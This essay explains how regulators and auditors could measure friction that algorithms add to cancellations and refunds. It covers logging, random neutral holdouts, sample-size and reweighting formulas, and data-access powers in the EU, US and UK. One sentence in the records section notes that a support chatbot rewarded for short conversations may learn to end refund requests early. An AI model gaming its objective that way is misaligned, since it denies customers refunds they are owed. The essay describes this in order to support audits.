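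For common actions such as cancelling, a required design is probably better than either approach. A company can lengthen a cancellation process in more ways than any list could include, but a button that leads directly to a confirmation page leaves an algorithm little to adjust. A required design works less well for refunds or disputes, where the company may have good reason to ask questions and the right number depends on the claim, so the law has to rely mostly on a general standard in those cases.

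## What would an audit of optimized friction require?

An audit of optimized friction would compare how easily people complete a task under a company's automated system and in a plain version, then trace any difference to its cause. A recording can show that a company lacks a cancellation button the law requires, but not why an algorithm gave one member a longer process than another. To find out why, the auditor needs the company's records and, ideally, a random group of users who always get the plain version. No published audit appears to have done all of this, although many companies keep similar records for their own experiments.

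### The records

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The objective and its constraints | Whether friction raises the system's score, and whether users' lost time lowers it |
| Every variant served | Pages and replies that test accounts never reached |
| Assignment probabilities | Which users were likely to get the harder variant |
| Experiment results | Whether the company knew that a simpler version worked |
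| Prompts and model versions | Instructions to retain customers, and the date of each change |
| Transcripts | Delays and false statements in conversations |
| Outcomes by user group | Who gave up, and who went on paying without using the service |

The auditor needs the exact objective, including its weights and the period it covers, because "improve retention" could describe many different objectives. At the invented streaming service, the algorithm's choice between the short and the long cancellation flow depended on whether the company's objective included a penalty for taking up members' time. An objective that looks harmless can still produce friction. If a company rewards its support chatbot for short conversations, the chatbot may learn to end refund requests early.

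When a language model writes each page or reply on the spot, the company has to save what the user saw, since the same prompt can produce something different next time. It also has to record the probability of each choice when the system makes it, because a bandit algorithm's probabilities change as it learns. One line of a useful log might show that a member asked to cancel on 14 March, had a 95 per cent chance of getting the long cancellation flow, got it, left on the third page, and was still paying a month later.

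Experiment records should include tests that the company abandoned. Amazon stopped its Lucent project after clearer pages reduced sign-ups, so an archive of only the adopted designs would have omitted some of the best evidence in the Prime case. If staff had to register each experiment before it started, unwelcome results would be harder to leave out of the records.

### Outside tests, logs and test runs

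Test accounts can't reproduce most customers' histories, but they give an auditor a record that the company doesn't control, which can be used to check the company's logs. If the auditor made 40 visits and the logs contain only 37 of them, the logs are incomplete. If a log entry shows the short flow when the auditor's video shows the long one, the entry is wrong, which is a more serious problem.

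The logs cover real customers, including those who have subscribed for ten years or tried to cancel before. These records can show how common a variant was and what happened to the people who got it, but they can't directly show what would have happened to the same people with a different variant.

An auditor can investigate causes by running a copy of the system. The auditor gives the copy thousands of invented customers who differ in one respect, such as account age, and compares the flows it chooses for them. The auditor can also change the objective and see whether the long flow disappears. But invented customers don't get tired, so this method can't measure how many people give up. The copy may also differ from the live system. To check, the auditor can run a sample of past requests through the copy and compare its choices with the logged ones.

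Companies have legitimate secrets, such as their fraud rules and model designs, and an audit doesn't require them to publish the algorithm or even give the auditor a copy to keep. The auditor can work on the company's own computers and take away only totals, since the main question is what the system did to users.

### Protected tasks and the neutral baseline

Before seeing any results, the auditor should choose the protected tasks, meaning those that the company's financial interest should not make harder. Good candidates are tasks where the user's aim is clear and success costs the company money, such as cancelling, claiming a refund, refusing to share data or reaching staff.

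An audit should treat each task as starting with the first clear sign of intent, such as typing "cancel" into the help search, and ending only when the account and the billing records show that the task succeeded.

The company can write the neutral baseline, but the auditor should approve it, because a clumsy baseline would make the normal flow look good. If the company offers departing members a discount, the baseline should include the same offer, so that the offer doesn't cause a difference between the two versions.

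Companies may object that some of their extra steps prevent fraud. These steps can stay in the baseline if the company shows that they work. Suppose an extra identity check on refunds stops 40 false claims of $50 each but also leads 300 honest customers to abandon $50 claims. The company avoids $2,000 in fraud and keeps $15,000 that it owes customers. It could get such figures by waiving the check for a small random share of low-value claims and investigating those claims afterwards. The auditor can keep the details confidential so that thieves don't learn which claims skip the check.

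### A random neutral group

The company then randomly assigns a small share of its users, say 5 per cent, to the baseline. This group, called a holdout, must include long-standing customers as well as new ones, and its members must get the same version each time they return. To stop the company from choosing who goes into the group, the auditor can supply a secret number that a program uses to assign each user.

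Comparing users of the optimized system with the neutral group shows how the system affects users at any given time. As in an A/B test, random assignment rules out other explanations for a difference between the groups, such as a price rise, but it doesn't rule out chance.

The auditor compares the share of each group that finishes within, for example, two minutes, ten minutes and a day. The groups are also worth comparing on charges after a cancellation request and on repeated attempts to cancel.

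For the streaming service, the long flow brings in $2.10 more per cancellation attempt than the short one. Putting 300 members on the short flow would therefore cost about $630 in first-month revenue. A company that calls this too expensive is admitting that it depends on the extra revenue.

### How many people?

The size of each group, or arm, depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. For two arms of equal size, a standard approximation is:

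n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, and p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so an auditor testing a harmless system has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

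Suppose 90 per cent of people finish the baseline and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 85 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

Detecting a fall to 88 per cent would take about 3,800 people per arm. A company that tested only 50 people per arm would miss a fall to 85 per cent almost nine times in ten, so its finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence against a fall of that size.

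Each subgroup needs its own 680 people per arm. To check a group that makes up a fifth of members, the auditor needs about 3,400 members in each arm. Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With ten independent groups and a harmless system, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference. The auditor can reduce that risk by lowering the significance level to 0.5 per cent for each group, but each group then needs about 1,160 people per arm.

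If the neutral group is 5 per cent of the sample, the auditor needs about 300 people in that group and 5,800 in the other, or 6,100 cancellation attempts in total. A large service could reach that number in days. A company with 100 attempts a month would need about five years, or about 14 months if it split its members equally between the two groups.

Small companies therefore need a different approach. If a company shows everyone the same cancellation flow, an auditor can walk through it and count the steps. Many small companies rent their cancellation software from a supplier, which could run one audit across all its customers. Fifty shops with 30 cancellation attempts a month each would provide 6,100 attempts in about four months.

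An audit can require far fewer people if the auditor knows which users to examine. Suppose the long flow reaches only 2 per cent of members and cuts their completion rate from 92 to 30 per cent. An auditor who compared overall averages would need about 8,000 people per arm to detect this, but about a dozen per arm would be enough if the auditor could pick out the affected members. This requires the system to also log which flow it would have chosen for members of the neutral group. The auditor can then compare neutral-group members whom the system would have sent to the long flow with members whom it did send there.

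Sorting members by the system's own estimate of how each flow would affect them also reduces the need for sensitive data, such as their ages or incomes. Comparing the sorted groups will show whether members have trouble leaving, even if they belong to a group with no name, such as people who subscribe through an old phone and rarely open emails.

### Estimating from logs

If the company never kept a random neutral group, the auditor may still be able to use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a neutral policy would have performed. This method gives more weight to people who got the neutral version when the system was unlikely to give it to them. For example, someone who had a 10 per cent chance of getting it represents ten similar people.

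For a policy that gives everyone the neutral version, the estimate is:

estimated completion rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (cᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The sum covers only people who got the neutral version, but n counts everyone in the log. For each person i, cᵢ is 1 if they finished and 0 if they didn't, and pᵢ is the probability that the system would give them the neutral version.

Take 1,000 members who tried to cancel at a service whose algorithm mostly sends easily discouraged people to a longer flow:

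| | Persistent | Easily worn out |
|---|---|---|
| Members who tried to cancel | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of getting the neutral flow | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Got the neutral flow | 720 | 20 |
| Finished it | 684 | 14 |
| Finished ÷ chance | 760 | 140 |

The weighted total is 900, so about 90 per cent of all members would have finished if everyone had got the neutral flow. The unweighted rate among members who did get it is 698 out of 740, or 94 per cent, which is too high because nearly all of those members were persistent. If 824 of the 1,000 members finished under the system the company used, optimization lowered the completion rate by an estimated 7.6 percentage points.

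The estimate is fragile because the results of only 20 people stand in for those of 200. If 11 of those 20 had finished instead of 14, the estimate would have fallen from 90 to 87 per cent. The logged probabilities also have to be right. An auditor can check this by confirming that about nine in ten of the people with a logged probability of 0.9 got the neutral flow.

The method fails if the system never gave some people the neutral version. If the easily worn-out members had no chance of getting it, they would add nothing to the sum, and the formula would give 760 out of 1,000, or 76 per cent, as if none of them could have finished. Leaving them out of the total as well gives 95 per cent, which is the rate for persistent members alone. The right answer is 90 per cent, but nobody could work that out from the log. Giving the neutral version to a random 5 per cent of members prevents the problem,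 because everyone then has at least a 5 per cent chance of getting it.

Long sequences also make old logs hard to reweight. If each of four pages has a one in ten chance of being the plain version, only one member in 10,000 will see four plain pages in a row. A chatbot's exact replies are even rarer. For these systems, randomly assigning a group of members to a neutral version is much more practical than reweighting old logs.

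### Tracing the gap and testing again

Once the auditor has found a gap, the dates in the records may point to its cause. Suppose long-standing members began to have trouble cancelling in March, when the company changed the system's objective from one month's revenue to six months'. The auditor can run March's requests through a copy of the system with the old objective. If the share of members sent to the long flow drops from 60 to 10 per cent, the new objective is probably responsible. If the share doesn't change, the cause may be a handwritten rule, such as one that requires customers with an unpaid bill to phone. To test a chatbot, the auditor can repeat the same conversations without the instruction to retain customers.

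The company should test again after removing a bad flow, because the algorithm may replace it with another profitable one. It should also retest whenever it changes the objective, the other variants, the prompt or the model, and whenever its supplier updates the model. A system that keeps learning can change even when nobody edits it, so a permanent neutral group is safer than a yearly test.

Companies may also learn to game the measurement. A company that knows the audit counts completed cancellations could make the cancellation link harder to find, or let people cancel quickly and then delay their refunds. It might even recognise the auditor and behave differently during the audit, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An auditor can make gaming harder by keeping some of the measures secret until the results are in,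 and by comparing the company's figures with bank records and complaints.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives regulators access to most of these records, but only at very large services. Article 40 of the text published by the Council of the European Union requires these services to give regulators the data they need to check compliance and, on request, to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. Under Article 72, the European Commission can order access to a company's databases and algorithms, make it keep documents, and bring in outside experts. Refusing can cost a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

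An order to preserve documents is especially useful when a system overwrites its own settings. In January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to preserve records of changes to its recommendation algorithm throughout that year. *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* (Armangau, 2025) reports that the Commission also requested internal documents and access to some of X's technical interfaces.

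In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok that relied partly on the company's internal data and documents. One complaint was that TikTok's tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss and introduced "limited friction". That complaint concerned a lack of protective friction, but the same kinds of record could also reveal manipulative friction.

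A service falls under these rules if about a tenth of the EU's population uses it each month and the Commission designates it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Booking.com, Temu and Shein among the designated companies, and ChatGPT joined them in August 2026 as a very large search engine. The law's audit and data-access duties therefore now apply to a major chatbot, but not to a typical subscription service, such as a gym or a newspaper, even if many people struggle to cancel it.

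Independent researchers can apply for internal data too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they may request, including the results of A/B tests, data used to personalise recommendations, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. The research has to concern "systemic risks" to society. These include harm to consumer protection, so a study of obstructive cancellation on a large marketplace might qualify.

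The regulation also limits the trade secrets objection. A company can't automatically refuse a request because of commercial concerns. If the request would expose its secrets, the company can ask for changes, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, such as having researchers work in a secure environment that the data never leaves.

So far the route for researchers has been slow. It opened in late October 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that none had led to access by 20 May. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, where the regulator had not yet sent any company a formal request as of mid-2026, according to the law firm Matheson. Even after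 such a request, the company can seek amendments, ask for mediation or go to court.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their application for TikTok data. They applied on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days. The application failed five of seven conditions, including proof that they were university researchers, because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. They accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But they conclude that researchers need lawyers and security staff from the start, which will exclude many small teams.

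Researchers can ask platforms directly for data that is already public, but approval rates vary widely. Notes from a March 2026 conference on snurb.info report that X rejected about three-quarters of these applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Some platforms' forms demand information well beyond what the law requires, so researchers may have to complete unnecessary steps to get the data.

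Privacy is a more serious objection than trade secrets, particularly for transcripts, in which customers may mention illness or debt. In October 2025, the Commission accused TikTok of giving researchers too little public data. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the Digital Services Act and the EU's privacy law "in direct tension", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). For vetted researchers' requests, the Commission's regulation partly resolves this conflict by treating the duty to provide data as a legal basis for processing it. The auditor should still collect as little data as possible. Completion rates require only counts, and a program can remove names from transcripts before anyone reads a sample. Counts for very small groups should stay private because they could identify someone.

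### American and British powers

Although the US has no equivalent of Article 40, the FTC can demand documents and data from almost any company it is investigating, whatever its size. But in the Prime case, the agency learned only from a leak how much Amazon had not handed over. Companies would find it harder to leave things out if the FTC demanded specific records, such as every variant and its assignment log for a given month, rather than a search of chosen employees' emails.

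The FTC can also study an industry without suspecting a particular company. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies with companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to young users. It could send similar orders to subscription companies, requesting their optimization objectives and experiment results.

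After a case, an order can require a company to keep records and report on its compliance. Amazon's settlement bars a difficult cancellation process for ten years, but an algorithm could find new obstacles in that time. Future orders could require the company to maintain a random neutral group and report the results to the agency every quarter. This would make "difficult" measurable, at least for that company.

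In February 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called this "the most burdensome" request it had received from any regulator. On 30 October the High Court rejected the three companies' legal challenge to the request, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The request concerned online safety law, which doesn't cover cancellation, but companies would probably object to a friction audit on similar grounds. The burden is much smaller if a system records its choices as it makes them than if engineers have to reconstruct them two years later.

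### Auditors whom the company pays

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces as well as its rules on illegal content. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors are ineligible if they sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and their fee may not depend on the result. The company must change auditors after ten consecutive years.

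These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the company still chooses the auditor and might not rehire a strict one. Regulators could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Very large services already pay an annual supervision fee under the Act, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, so a levy for audits would not be a radical change.

Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument but could not force a change, because a company that disagrees with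 an auditor's recommendation only has to explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

A yearly report can also record a problem without reducing it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) presented evidence that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta wrote those assessments itself and can still contest the findings. Reports and audits under the Act mainly check whether companies follow its procedures, and as Scott and Jahangir point out, they don't establish whether users are safe. An auditor could approve a company's policy on fair design without measuring how many people manage to cancel. Requiring completion rates from a random neutral group would close that gap for friction.

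Regulators can disagree about how an audit should be done even after one of them has proved a violation. X's plan to correct the failures behind its €120 million fine includes an external audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered the audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). X has six months to make the changes before it submits the audit, so the results should arrive in 2027.
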